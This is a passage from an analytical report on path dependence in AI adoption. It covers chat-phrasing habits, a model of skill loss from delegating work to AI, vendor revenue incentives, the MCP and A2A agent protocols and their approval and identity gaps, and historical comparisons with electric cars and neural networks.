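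To measure paradigm lock-in, a researcher would have to estimate a firm's costs of switching between agents and assistants from the same vendor. Ramp's vendor shares can't be used to estimate these costs, because a payment to Anthropic might be for a chat subscription or a coding agent.

### Habits that move with the user

People quickly settle into ways of using AI chat. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied 139,535 chat sessions from April 2023 to May 2024, drawn from 7,955 users who had agreed to share their logs. They separated the task in each session's first message from the wording around it, such as "please" or "can you".

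Among the 2,032 most regular users, new kinds of task kept appearing at a steady rate, but new kinds of phrasing soon became rare. The fitted curves give about 14 kinds of task by the twentieth session but only three or four kinds of phrasing. More than half of those phrasings had appeared by the fifth session. Different users kept different phrasings, so they don't seem to have been discovering a single best style.

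Zhu and colleagues found that users who wrote "please" in their first five sessions used it in 29% of later sessions, compared with 2.5% for other users. A chance early choice may have become a habit, or polite people may stay polite. The study adjusted for differences between users, but early use of "please" is itself a fixed difference between users, so the adjustment can't fully separate the two explanations. Zhu and colleagues say their data can't support causal claims.

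Users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began to vary their phrasing again, even though the page layout was the same. A better model may therefore loosen settled habits, although the people who chose to try GPT-4 may already have been inclined to experiment.

These habits do little to keep users with one vendor, because the same phrases work in any chat box. They could still make people slower to adopt something other than chat. The logs can't measure any such delay, because everyone in the study was using a chat box.

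### When delegation erodes skill

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a worker whose skill grows when she does tasks herself and fades when she gives them to AI. Let *θ* be her skill and *p* the share of tasks she delegates, both between 0 and 1. Her skill rises when

(1 − *p*)(1 − *θ*) > Δ *p* *θ*.

The left side is what she learns from practice, and the right side is what she forgets, with Δ setting how fast she forgets it. She also increases how much she delegates when the AI performs better than she does, and reduces it when the AI performs worse.

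In the paper's default case, the AI's skill is 0.5 and Δ is 2. Suppose a worker starts with the same skill as the AI. If she initially delegates 30% of her tasks, learning (0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35) exceeds forgetting (2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.30). She becomes better than the AI, delegates less and improves further, until she does everything herself. If she initially delegates 40%, forgetting (0.40) exceeds learning (0.30). She falls behind the AI, delegates more and ends up with no skill.

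The boundary between these two outcomes is one third of her tasks. If the AI's skill rises to 0.6, the boundary falls to a quarter or lower, so the worker who started at 30% also loses her skill. AI help can improve her results for a while even if it leaves her worse off in the long run than if she had never used it.

There are two possible outcomes because how much she delegates depends on performance. If her employer fixed that share at 40%, her skill would settle at about 0.43 wherever it began. So in this model, a rule that reserved some work for unaided practice would keep her skill from collapsing completely.

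Huang and Vishnoi intend the model to describe the general pattern, not to predict what happens to real workers. The loss of all skill comes from a simplifying assumption, and how much skill workers in a real trade would lose depends on how fast they forget. But the model does illustrate a dependence on AI that changing vendors doesn't remove. A worker who has lost her skill can switch to another AI product tomorrow, but she would need months of practice to work alone again, with worse results in the meantime.

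### Graders and meters

Developers also have reasons to keep moving towards agents. They train agents by building environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts a job and a program grades the result. Tests can grade the invoice repair in seconds, but grading whether the model should have stopped to ask about the due date requires someone to judge what the firm would have wanted. Jobs that don't involve a human partway through are therefore cheaper to turn into training, and better agents bring in revenue that pays for more environments. Every AI company has these incentives, so competition between them wouldn't correct the trend. If most available programmers have learned their trade by managing agents, toolmakers may add to the trend by designing for them.

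Where vendors charge by the token, revenue may push in the same direction. In the earlier example of ten programmers, agents would bring in 96% of the revenue at a uniform price per token. Anthropic calculates its annual run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of metered sales by 13 and adding 12 months of subscriptions, according to a Reuters Breakingviews passage quoted in Willison (2026). A metered customer who moves from chat to agents would therefore raise the run rate within weeks.

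Metered use reportedly brought in 80% of Anthropic's $16.29 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, but that share is harder to confirm. In the prospectus, as quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, Anthropic expects consumption-based revenue to remain "the substantial majority" of the total, which could mean 65% or 90% as well as 80%. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* also gives roughly 80%, but as the share of revenue from enterprise customers, some of whom pay for subscriptions.

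Metering also gives customers a reason to use agents less. The Decoder reports that Uber's technology chief said the company had already spent its AI budget for 2026. The expensive Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic in the model's first month, according to Ramp Economics Lab. Engineering teams, the main buyers of coding agents, accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, but their spending had fallen since the summer. Customer support's share had risen from 0.8% in June to 13.3%. Kharazian suggests that customer service chatbots may be the reason, which would make a form of chat one of the fastest-growing sources of metered revenue.

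## The contest over protocols for connecting AI agents

Protocols, the shared rules for messages between programs, determine whether a connector for accounting software works with one vendor's agent or with every vendor's. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI application to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent hand work to another. Each began as one company's project, and competitors now support both.

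### Why rivals share a protocol

Five AI products and 20 business tools need 100 connectors if every pair has its own. With a shared protocol, each product and tool implements the protocol once, for a total of 25 implementations. Jochen Schlosser, technology chief of the advertising company Adform, estimates that custom integrations with platforms that sell ad space take 250 to 350 days of work, compared with 50 on a shared standard (Rijo, 2026, *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale*).

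Firms can still fail to adopt a standard that would benefit them all. The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in 1985 that this can happen when each firm is unsure what the others will do. In a simplified version, two vendors each gain 3 if both adopt a protocol, but a vendor that adopts it alone loses 2. If a vendor thinks its rival will follow with probability *q*, adopting pays when

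3*q* − 2(1 − *q*) > 0, which is the same as *q* > 0.4.

Two vendors that each put the chance at 30% will both wait, although both would gain by moving. A list of well-known supporters can raise their estimates above 40% before anyone has written any code.

The protocol's inventor must also decide whether to give it away. In *Information Rules* (1999), the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian calculate a firm's reward as the total value added to the industry multiplied by the firm's share of it. If a private protocol would give a laboratory 60% of a $100 million market, and an open one 20% of a $500 million market, opening the protocol raises the laboratory's reward from $60 million to $100 million. JVC made a similar bet when it shared VHS with its competitors. Opening a protocol suits AI laboratories because they make their money from models, which are more useful with a better supply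 of tools.

### One refund, two protocols

Suppose a customer tells a shop that her $48 order never arrived. The shop's agent has to check the order, and a payment company's agent has to return the money.

The shop gives AI applications access to its orders through a program called an MCP server. *Explaining MCP* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the application around the model requests a list of the server's operations, calls one and receives a structured answer. Here the agent finds an operation for looking up orders, sends the order number and gets back the delivery status and the price, 4800 cents.

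The shop's agent requests the refund through A2A, following the steps Rijo (2026) describes in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*. It first fetches the payment agent's "agent card", a file at a standard web address that lists the payment agent's skills, where to send requests and how to log in. It then logs in and sends the request. The payment agent can answer immediately or open a task, which the shop's agent can follow until it ends.

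The task starts as "submitted" and moves to "working". If the payment agent needs the customer's account details, it changes the state to "input required" and waits. If it needs further credentials, it changes the state to "auth required". The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. On completion the shop's agent receives the result, such as a receipt, but it never has access to the payment agent's reasoning, memory or tools.

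A refund can go wrong even if every message follows the protocol's rules. At a Tokyo conference in September 2026, Angie Jones of the Agentic AI Foundation, which now oversees both protocols, asked her audience to imagine an agent that refunded $4,800 instead of $48. In her scenario, described in @IT's *「48ドルの返金が4800ドルに」 AIエージェントの暴走を止める、本番運用の勘所*, the order data recorded 4800 cents, but the model left out the word "cents" when it called the refund tool. A protocol that checks only the form of a message would accept the number. Somebody has to choose to add a safeguard. The tool's designer could require a currency unit, or the payment company could have a person confirm refunds above $500.

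### Two company projects in one foundation

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. Dubach's *MCP vs A2A in 2026* reports that OpenAI added MCP support to its kit for building agents in March 2025 and to a developer mode in ChatGPT that September. Google DeepMind also adopted MCP.

Google announced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) on 9 April 2025 with more than 50 partners. On 23 June it gave the protocol to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host for open software projects. *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation* (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025) lists Google's cloud rivals Amazon and Microsoft among the founding members. IBM had its own Agent Communication Protocol, which *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* (Caballar and Stryker) describes as similar. IBM's team merged it into A2A in August 2025.

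In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new part of the Linux Foundation that Anthropic co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. MCP and A2A shared only the Linux Foundation as a parent organisation at the time, although Sista AI's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Explained* places them in the same governance structure by late 2025. A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026, as Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported on 17 August and A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) confirmed ten days later.

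The same organization could host both protocols because they do different jobs. Google's Rao Surapaneni says in The Information's *Panel Recap* that MCP works well for one department with full access to its data and tools, while A2A is for work that crosses departmental boundaries. Firms still disagree about related tasks.

| What firms need to agree on | Main proposals | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
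| How AI applications use tools | MCP | The main laboratories support it |
| How agents hand over work | A2A | IBM's rival has merged into it, but the extent of use is unclear |
| How agents find and identify one another | Agentic Resource Discovery, AGNTCY, Agent Network Protocol and others | Unsettled |
| How agents buy things | Google's Universal Commerce Protocol; OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol | Two separate standards |

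Nguyen argues in *The Agent Interoperability Landscape* that 2025 brought rapid consolidation, which fits the top half of the table. Branscombe's account in *The protocol proliferation problem* (2026) is closer to the bottom half. She describes three different protocols that share the initials ACP and quotes a Forrester analyst who sees "a land grab". She also points out that control over how agents find services can affect which services they find. In *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack*, Agent Community found no settled protocol for discovery as of April 2026, but it maintains one of the competing proposals and benefits if the question stays open.

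### Supporters and users

A company can quickly endorse a protocol and never use it. A2A had more than 150 supporting organisations by July 2025, according to Dubach. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* gave the same number for the protocol's first anniversary, and the project repeated it in a post in August 2026. These figures give no evidence of growth over the thirteen months, although the number could have risen and still been reported as "more than 150".

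Download counts are weak evidence in a different way, because automated testing systems often fetch a fresh copy each time they run. AgentScout's *AI Agent Ecosystem Intelligence* reports that MCP's developer kits reached 97 million downloads a month in March 2026. If a typical project downloaded them 50 times a day, about 65,000 projects could produce the whole total. AgentScout also reports that A2A reached version 1.2 that month, when the project had only just released 1.0, so its figures need some caution. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) cites Anthropic's own count of over 10,000 active public MCP servers at the end of 2025. That count is better evidence because somebody had to build each server, though it doesn't show how often anyone calls them.

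The directory *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* found 421 providers with an agent card at the standard web address. It rated only 258 of the cards as valid under version 1.0 and concluded that the format was fragmenting faster than it was spreading, but a single count can't show how fast either is happening. The grading is also doubtful. The directory treats a field called "supportedInterfaces" as an error, but the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* lists it as part of the new version, so some of the failed cards may be up to date.

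A picture caption in Rijo's November 2026 explainer gives a lower estimate, that 5 of 22 AI firms use A2A. The caption doesn't name the firms or define what counts as use, so readers can't check the figure or compare it with the 150 supporters.

Low use may also reflect low demand. In a Deloitte survey reported by Inc. Russia, only about 15% of 501 executives described large-scale, coordinated use of several agents at their companies. A firm with one agent has little reason to adopt A2A. PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk* reports that a scan of more than 3 million websites found only 26 using Google's commerce protocol four months after its launch, even though Walmart, Visa and Shopify had backed it from the start.

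Firms that adopt a protocol can sometimes drop it easily. *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA* reports that in March 2026 Perplexity's technology chief announced the company was dropping MCP internally in favour of ordinary web interfaces. If many firms can still make such a switch without much difficulty, MCP's lead is not yet lock-in.

### How safety enters a specification

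In the refund example, the payment agent should verify who is asking, the shop's agent should have permission to ask, and someone should approve any unusual amount. MCP and A2A provide some of this protection but leave much of it to the firms that use them.

| Property | Early versions | Later additions | What firms still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | An A2A agent's owner writes its card | Optional signatures on cards, July 2025 | Whether to sign, and how to check the company behind the card |
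| Authorisation | A2A launched with standard login methods; MCP had none of its own | MCP added a login system in March 2025 and later tied each access token to one server | Whether an MCP server uses it, and who may do what |
| Approval | A2A could pause for missing input; MCP advised that a person should be able to refuse a tool call | A2A's "auth required" and "rejected" states | Whether a person or another program responds |

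Google named "secure by default" as a design principle in *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, and A2A supported established login methods from the start. MCP at first mostly connected desktop applications to files and programs on the same computer, where a separate login seemed less necessary. When developers began connecting it to remote servers, they needed login rules that the first version lacked.

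Those rules cover how an agent presents its credentials, not what it should be allowed to do with them. In CBINEWS's *只有MCP和A2A，撑不起10万级AI智能体群* (2026), Kevin Paige, security chief at C1.ai, compares the two protocols to a dial tone, which makes a call possible but doesn't determine who may place it. A shop could let its agent refund any amount, and every protocol check would still succeed.

A signature on an agent card shows that the holder of a particular key issued the card and that nobody has altered it since, but a dishonest company can sign its card too. IAB Tech Lab, an advertising standards body, therefore checks companies separately. According to PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab's agent registry hits 10*, an agent can enter the lab's registry only if the company's domain name, legal entity and privacy registration match. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a newer standard for registering agents, includes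 an optional field for methods of establishing trust. If the field is empty, the entry helps others find the agent but gives them no reason to trust it.

The approval states are weaker than their names suggest, because neither requires a person to respond. The payment agent might pause and ask the shop to confirm a $4,800 payment, and the shop's agent could confirm it a second later. A2A labels messages from the requesting side "user" even when the requester is an agent, so the label wouldn't show whether a manager had agreed. A company that wants human approval must require it in its own harness and keep its own record of approvals.

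Optional protections can still become common, as encryption did on the web through HTTPS, but getting them adopted takes work beyond publishing a specification.

### Replaceable vendors and a less replaceable form

Shared protocols make some vendors easier to replace. Adobe built its marketing agent on MCP and A2A, and Gilbane's *Adobe integrates agentic CX Enterprise Coworker into AI platforms* (2026) reports that customers can use it inside ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Microsoft Copilot. A marketing team could switch between these assistants and keep its Adobe agent. The UK's competition regulator, the CMA, also expects strong interoperability standards to help consumers switch.

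Access to the same tools removes only some of the barriers to switching vendors, since neither protocol alone transfers a user's history and preferences. France's Autorité de la concurrence (2026) urged companies to improve portability as well as interoperability. It found that people often use several agents in parallel, which limits lock-in, but that technical barriers make this harder. It also cited an estimate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held over 84% of the AI agent sector in May 2026. A protocol could make it easy to switch among these three without helping a fourth company grow.

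The two protocols affect the choice between assistants and agents differently. MCP works for both. Hindustan Times' *Sonos and Plaud define AI utility* describes using ChatGPT to control Sonos speakers through MCP, with a person making each request. In Arthur's model, a connector like this raises the value of both options and may leave the gap between them unchanged. Agents probably gain somewhat more, since they can call dozens of tools in one job. UK regulators, in a paper covered by PPC Land's *UK regulators warn agentic AI is already here*, credit MCP and A2A with making it "much easier" to build agents that use tools.

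A2A favours agents more clearly, because it is useful only when software hands a job to an agent. Every company that publishes an agent card makes delegation slightly more useful, whichever vendor's agent is delegating. If the payment company in the refund example closed its refund form and telephone line because most requests now came from software, a shop that wanted its staff to handle refunds would have nowhere to send the requests. Such closures would be a better sign of lock-in to agents than the number of agent cards.

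Handing work between agents also makes supervision harder. If a job passes through four agents from four companies, the person responsible can inspect only the one she controls and must rely on what the other three return. But A2A's pause states give a supervised agent a standard way to stop and ask for input, which custom integrations may lack. The protocol can therefore support close supervision or almost none, depending on how firms configure their agents.

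### What a small contributor can still change

A2A is still open to revision. According to Rijo, the stable version in November 2026 was 1.0.1, and version 1.1 was a release candidate. Version 1.0 renamed methods, task states and parts of the agent card less than a year after the protocol's launch, so the maintainers were willing to break existing software.

They would find that harder now. The Agentic AI Foundation guide reports that the JavaScript developer kit took four months to catch up with version 1.0, and the project has to maintain kits for six languages. The directory of agent cards also found 36 providers whose cards were still at a web address that A2A had abandoned in July 2025.

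A small contributor therefore has a better chance of adding to a protocol than of changing what is already in it. For example, an optional field that recorded whether a person or a program had approved a step would not break anyone's software. But it would do little by itself, because busy developers leave optional fields blank. The contributor would need to write code that makes the developer kits fill in the field by default, and a test that flags when it is missing. A few engineers could do this, but persuading the maintainers to accept it would probably take longer, partly because large vendors are well represented among them. In Farrell and Saloner's 1988 model, committees are more likely than market competition to produce agreement on a standard, but they take longer.

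Standards for agent discovery and identity are more open to influence. A2A doesn't define a standard interface for registries, and the Linux Foundation lists registry work and security guidance among the next steps. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, August 2025) compares five approaches to registries. An Internet-Draft at the IETF, which develops internet standards, proposes a directory for agents that use MCP, A2A or other protocols. Anyone may submit such a draft, and many never become standards.

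Publishing another rival protocol is unlikely to work without large backers. Agentic Resource Discovery, the newest proposal in Branscombe's survey, has authors from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face and contributions from eight other companies. A funder with a small budget could instead pay an engineer to join a group like this while it is still drafting and argue for a required identity check before thousands of agents depend on a version without one.

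## How settled technologies were displaced: electric cars and neural networks

A funder who misses the drafting of a standard may get another chance years later. Petrol cars replaced most electric cars early in the twentieth century, and by the early 1970s most AI researchers had abandoned neural networks for programs that follow explicit rules. Electric cars came back after about a century and neural networks after about forty years.

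### Why a breakthrough helps outsiders

An established firm's lead consists largely of skills, machines and suppliers that suit one technology, so a discontinuity that calls for different ones makes much of that lead worthless. In Arthur's model, people who prefer B give up on it once A is ten adoptions ahead. If A leads by 50 and a breakthrough wipes out the benefit of all but five of those adoptions, these people will start choosing B again.

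In 1988 the economists Carlota Perez and Luc Soete applied this idea to countries trying to catch up with richer ones. A country that enters a mature industry has to match the leaders' large factories and decades of experience. When a technology is new, nobody has that experience, factories are still small, and much of the necessary knowledge is available from universities. A latecomer with good engineers can therefore enter cheaply.

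*Catch-up cycles and changes in industrial leadership* (Lee and Malerba, 2017) credits Perez and Soete with the term "windows of opportunity" and adds to the ways a window can open. New technology can open one, but so can a change in demand, such as a new group of customers, or a change in institutions, such as a subsidy or regulation. A recession also counts as a demand window, because weak firms fail and newcomers can pick up their resources. Several windows can open together. Nokia overtook Motorola in mobile phones when digital technology arrived, individuals began buying phones, and the European Union supported a digital standard.

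Lee and Malerba point out that ignoring a new technology can be a reasonable choice, because it is often more expensive and less reliable at first. Motorola's continued heavy investment in analogue phones may therefore have been reasonable, though it looks foolish now. Suppose an experienced firm makes 100 units an hour with the old method and a newcomer makes 60, while either would make 80 with the new one. By switching, the experienced firm would lose 20 units an hour and the newcomer would gain 20, so the newcomer is likely to switch first. If the new method eventually reaches 150 units an hour, the newcomer will already have years of practice with it.

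An open window doesn't guarantee a change. Samsung has led the market for memory chips through several generations of technology, and Ireland's software industry began to catch up with America's but never took the lead. Lee and Malerba studied which countries lead an industry, which is a different question from which design wins, since steel from Korea does the same job as steel from Japan.

It is also hard to tell in advance which losing technologies are finished. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) reviews work by Sood and Tellis, who followed 14 technologies in four markets and found that performance rose in steps separated by periods of little improvement. A technology that has stopped improving may have reached its limit or may be between steps.

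A disruption also doesn't always lead to something better. In the simulations in *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (2026), the same disruption helped firms discover better solutions in some conditions and hindered them in others. Firms that knew different things had more ideas to draw on, but also more knowledge that the disruption could make obsolete. Firms that had already converged had less knowledge to lose and perhaps more room for a fresh search, but they had fewer ideas to start from.

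### The first months of use

Windows also open and close inside each organisation that adopts a technology. Tyre and Orlikowski (1994), in *Windows of Opportunity*, examined how three manufacturing and service organisations introduced and modified new production technologies. They found a brief period after installation when users explored and changed the technology. Its use then became routine, often before problems were solved. Later changes came in bursts, after something unexpected happened or users discovered something new. *Exploiting Opportunities for Technological Improvement in Organizations*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that effort and attention fell dramatically "after the first few months of use".

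For her thesis, *Forces Underlying Patterns of Technological Adaptation in Multiple Service Environments*, Orsoni (1996) interviewed staff in seven service operations, including a mail service and a faculty club, to find out why technologies are adapted in bursts. She gives several possible reasons. Interrupting work is expensive, so organisations let problems accumulate and fix them together. People stop noticing familiar faults, and managers want output. Some parts of a technology can only change together. Learners also need a period of steady use to see what their last change did. But the pattern depends partly on the observer's time frame, since many separate bursts can add up to smooth progress across a whole factory.

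Three organisations are a small sample, but *The episodic process of learning by using* (Tyre and Orlikowski, 1996) describes the same alternation in a variety of production technologies. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, managers at several leading Japanese organisations deliberately used this alternation. If organisations treat AI agents in the same way, a hospital may settle its rules for approving an agent's actions within months of installing it, while the wider market is still changing. A funder could then achieve more with good default rules at installation than with better ones a year later.

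### Why petrol beat electricity

The American census of 1900 recorded a year's production of 1,681 steam cars, 1,575 electric cars and 936 petrol cars. Four years later, electric cars had lost their position, mainly because their production was still roughly 1,400 while petrol production had passed 18,000.

Short range was the main weakness of early electric cars. A lead battery of the time stored perhaps 20 watt-hours of energy per kilogram, while petrol contains about 12,000, so even an engine that wasted 90% of its fuel got about 1,200 watt-hours of work from each kilogram. An electric car could typically travel 20 to 40 miles before it needed hours of charging. The driver of a petrol car could carry spare fuel in a can and buy more at a general store. Electricity was also scarce outside towns. As late as 1935, about one American farm in ten had a mains supply.

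Two other well-known advantages of petrol cars, low prices and the electric starter, came too late to explain their initial lead. Ford introduced the Model T in 1908 and had cut its price to about $650 by 1912, when an electric roadster cost around $1,750. Also in 1912, Cadillac began selling cars with Charles Kettering's electric starter, which spared drivers the hard and sometimes dangerous work of turning a crank. By then petrol cars had been outselling electric ones for years. The starter removed one of the last reasons to prefer an electric car, and low prices made the gap in sales enormous.

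The historian David Kirsch gives more weight to chance and business decisions in *The Electric Vehicle and the Burden of History* (2000). He studied the Electric Vehicle Company, which ran electric cabs in New York from the late 1890s. It kept ownership of the cabs and swapped their batteries at a central garage, so passengers did not have to deal with charging. The company expanded too fast, maintained its batteries poorly and became the subject of a financial scandal. Kirsch argues that a better-run company could have kept electric vehicles in city service, alongside petrol cars for touring.

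This is plausible for cabs and delivery vans, which covered short distances and returned to the same garage every night. It is much less plausible for private cars, because buyers wanted to be able to drive into the country even if they seldom went. In Arthur's account, chance hurt steam cars when a 1914 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease led to the removal of the horse troughs where they filled up with water. But Ford alone was already making hundreds of thousands of petrol cars a year, so the outbreak can hardly have decided the contest. Different events around 1900 might have left electric vehicles with a lasting share of city traffic, but probably not with the whole market.

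### How electric cars came back

For most of the twentieth century, electric vehicles survived where their short range didn't matter. British dairies delivered milk in them, and warehouses used electric forklifts. These uses kept manufacturers in business but gave them little reason to develop a battery for long journeys.

The lithium-ion battery came to electric cars from another industry. Stanley Whittingham worked on lithium batteries at the oil company Exxon in the 1970s, and John Goodenough and Akira Yoshino later made them more powerful and safer. Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries for video cameras in 1991. Buyers of cameras, laptops and telephones then paid for decades of improvements. Micah Ziegler and Jessika Trancik found that the price of lithium-ion cells fell by about 97% between 1991 and 2018. BloombergNEF estimates that a complete battery pack cost more than $1,100 per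 kilowatt-hour in 2010 and $115 in 2024. At those prices, a 60-kilowatt-hour car battery fell from more than $66,000 to $6,900.

California had meanwhile tried to create a market by law. In 1990 its air quality regulator required that 2% of the cars sold by the largest manufacturers in 1998 produce no exhaust, rising to 10% in 2003. General Motors had shown a promising electric prototype earlier that year, which encouraged the regulator to see the target as realistic. The company built about 1,100 EV1s, based on the prototype, and leased them to drivers. But carmakers fought the rule, the regulator dropped its early targets in 1996, and General Motors took back its cars and crushed most of them.

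California's rule still had an effect through people and money. Alan Cocconi, an engineer who had worked on the General Motors prototype, co-founded AC Propulsion, a small company that in 2003 replaced the lead batteries in its electric sports car with thousands of cells of the kind used in laptops. Martin Eberhard and Marc Tarpenning saw the car and founded Tesla that year to sell something similar. Tesla's first large round of investment, in 2004, raised $7.5 million, most of it from Elon Musk. The rule, which had survived in a weaker form, also let makers of electric cars sell credits to companies that made too few. Tesla made its first quarterly profit, $11 million, in early 2013, when it earned $68 million from such credits.

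Tesla benefited from a recession too, as Lee and Malerba's account would predict. General Motors and Toyota gave up a shared factory in California after the financial crisis, and in 2010 Tesla bought it for $42 million. Building such a plant would have cost many times as much.

China backed electric cars for a different reason. Its manufacturers were decades behind in petrol engines, but nobody had much experience of making electric cars with lithium-ion batteries. The government funded research from 2001 and subsidised purchases from 2009. It later introduced a credit scheme similar to California's, and some large cities made number plates much easier to get for electric cars. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, put total Chinese support at about $231 billion between 2009 and 2023. *Green windows of opportunity* (Lema, Fu and Rabellotti, 2020) describes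 such windows as temporary circumstances that favour latecomers in industries central to the green economy. BYD, now one of the largest makers of electric cars, began by making batteries for telephones.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) counted more than 17 million electric car sales worldwide in 2024, over 20% of all new cars, and expected the share to exceed a quarter in 2025. Its count includes plug-in hybrids, which also have petrol engines. Almost half the cars sold in China in 2024 were electric, compared with about one in ten in the United States. Even so, electric cars were only about 4% of the cars on the world's roads at the end of that year, because people keep cars for a long time. Electric cars have gone a long way towards displacing petrol cars in new sales in China and a few small countries, such as Norway, but they are far from doing so elsewhere.

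### Why researchers abandoned neural networks

A neural network is made of simple units that each add up their inputs, giving some more weight than others, and pass on a signal. It learns by adjusting the weights. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, built one called the perceptron that learned to recognise simple patterns.

*Perceptrons* (1969), by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT, proved that networks with one layer of adjustable weights have strict limits. In the best-known example, a unit should switch on only when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The inputs have weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub>, and the unit switches on when the weighted sum exceeds a threshold *t*.

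- With both inputs off, the sum is 0 and the unit must stay off, so *t* is at least 0.
- With one input on, the unit must switch on, so *w*<sub>1</sub> > *t* and *w*<sub>2</sub> > *t*.
- With both on, the sum is *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>, which is more than 2*t* and therefore more than *t*. The unit switches on when it should stay off.

No choice of weights avoids this. A network with an extra layer can solve the problem easily by having one unit detect "at least one input" and another detect "both", then subtracting the second signal from the first. But nobody in the field had a good way to train the extra layer. Minsky and Papert wrote that they expected the extension to several layers to be "sterile", although they presented this as a judgement, not a proof.

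Their book gave the field a respectable reason to abandon neural networks, which it had largely decided to do already, according to a 1996 study by the sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed the researchers involved. He found that they already knew about many of the limits and that several groups had changed direction before the book came out because they couldn't train networks with more than one layer. Bernard Widrow at Stanford, for example, applied his learning method to filters for electronic signals. Rule-based AI was also attracting most of the money and students. Research on neural networks never stopped completely. The story that the book killed it for more than a decade became popular in the 1980s, partly because it made the revival more dramatic.

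Both accounts could be partly right. The book may have discouraged the few people who would otherwise have continued with an approach that was already struggling. But Olazaran's account gives less weight to a single event, and it implies that a more favorable assessment of perceptrons in 1969 would have changed little without a way to train networks with several layers.

### From backpropagation to AlexNet

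Small groups kept working on neural networks in the 1970s, including those of Stephen Grossberg in Boston, Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan. Around 1980, David Rumelhart, James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton formed the core of a group in San Diego. Its funders included the US Office of Naval Research and the System Development Foundation, a private foundation in California.

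In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a method called backpropagation could train networks with several layers. After the network produces an answer, a program measures the error and works backwards to calculate how much each weight contributed. If a signal from an early unit passes through a later weight of 0.8, for instance, raising that signal by 0.1 raises the output by 0.08. The program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error and repeats this for many examples. The method requires units that respond smoothly to small changes, so it uses a curve instead of the perceptron's abrupt threshold.

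Seppo Linnainmaa had already published the general mathematical method in Finland in 1970, and Paul Werbos had proposed using it for this kind of learning in 1974. So an answer to the main objection to neural networks existed for a dozen years before most of the people who needed it knew about it. Abandoning an approach leaves fewer people to notice such advances. With more researchers in the field, someone would probably have noticed this one sooner, although the computers of the 1970s could have trained only tiny networks anyway.

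Backpropagation led to useful products, including a system from Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs that read handwritten cheques. But large networks remained slow to train, and in the 1990s many researchers moved to other methods that were easier to analyse and worked better on small amounts of data. In 2004, when neural networks were again out of fashion, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) agreed to fund a programme under Hinton that brought LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others together for regular meetings.

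Faster hardware for neural networks came from video games. Graphics processors perform the same simple calculation on many parts of an image at once, and neural networks need the same kind of calculation. In 2007 Nvidia released software that let programmers use its graphics processors for other work. Two years later, Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford reported training some networks up to 70 times as fast as on an ordinary processor.

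The decisive demonstration was the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after learning from 1.2 million labelled examples. A program could name five categories for each photograph and made an error if none was right. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, that had an error rate of 15.3%. The next best team had 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. The 15.3% came from averaging several networks, but even a single network had an error rate of only about 18%. Training one took five to six days on two graphics cards that had sold for about $500 each. Within two years nearly every leading entry was a neural network.

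### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, used this history in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). An idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available computers and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Ordinary processors, which carry out complicated instructions one after another, suited rule-based programs, and so did the programming languages that AI researchers had developed. Neural networks need huge numbers of simple calculations that don't depend on one another. For example, one layer of AlexNet connects 4,096 units to another 4,096, which takes nearly 17 million multiplications for each image.

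Graphics processors greatly reduced the number of machines needed to train a large neural network. In 2012 a Google team trained a network with a billion weights on 1,000 machines. The following year, Adam Coates and colleagues at Stanford trained one of that size on three machines fitted with graphics processors. Only a few companies could have run the Google experiment, but many universities could afford three machines.

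Hooker worries that the success of neural networks makes them harder to replace. Google and other companies now design chips for neural networks, so a researcher whose idea doesn't suit those chips has to accept slow experiments or pay for a new chip. This is a form of increasing returns, because each successful network gives chip designers a reason to make the next one cheaper.

The word "lottery" exaggerates the part played by luck. AlexNet also depended on a huge collection of labelled photographs and on better training techniques, and faster chips would have achieved much less without them. Neural networks would probably have benefited eventually from any hardware that did many calculations at once. Hooker's argument gives good reason to suspect that some other neglected idea would now be winning if games had needed a different kind of chip, but nobody can identify that idea or show how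 well it would have worked.

### Comparing the two reversals

| | Electric cars | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Time from defeat to recovery | About 120 years to a fifth of new sales | About 43 years to AlexNet |
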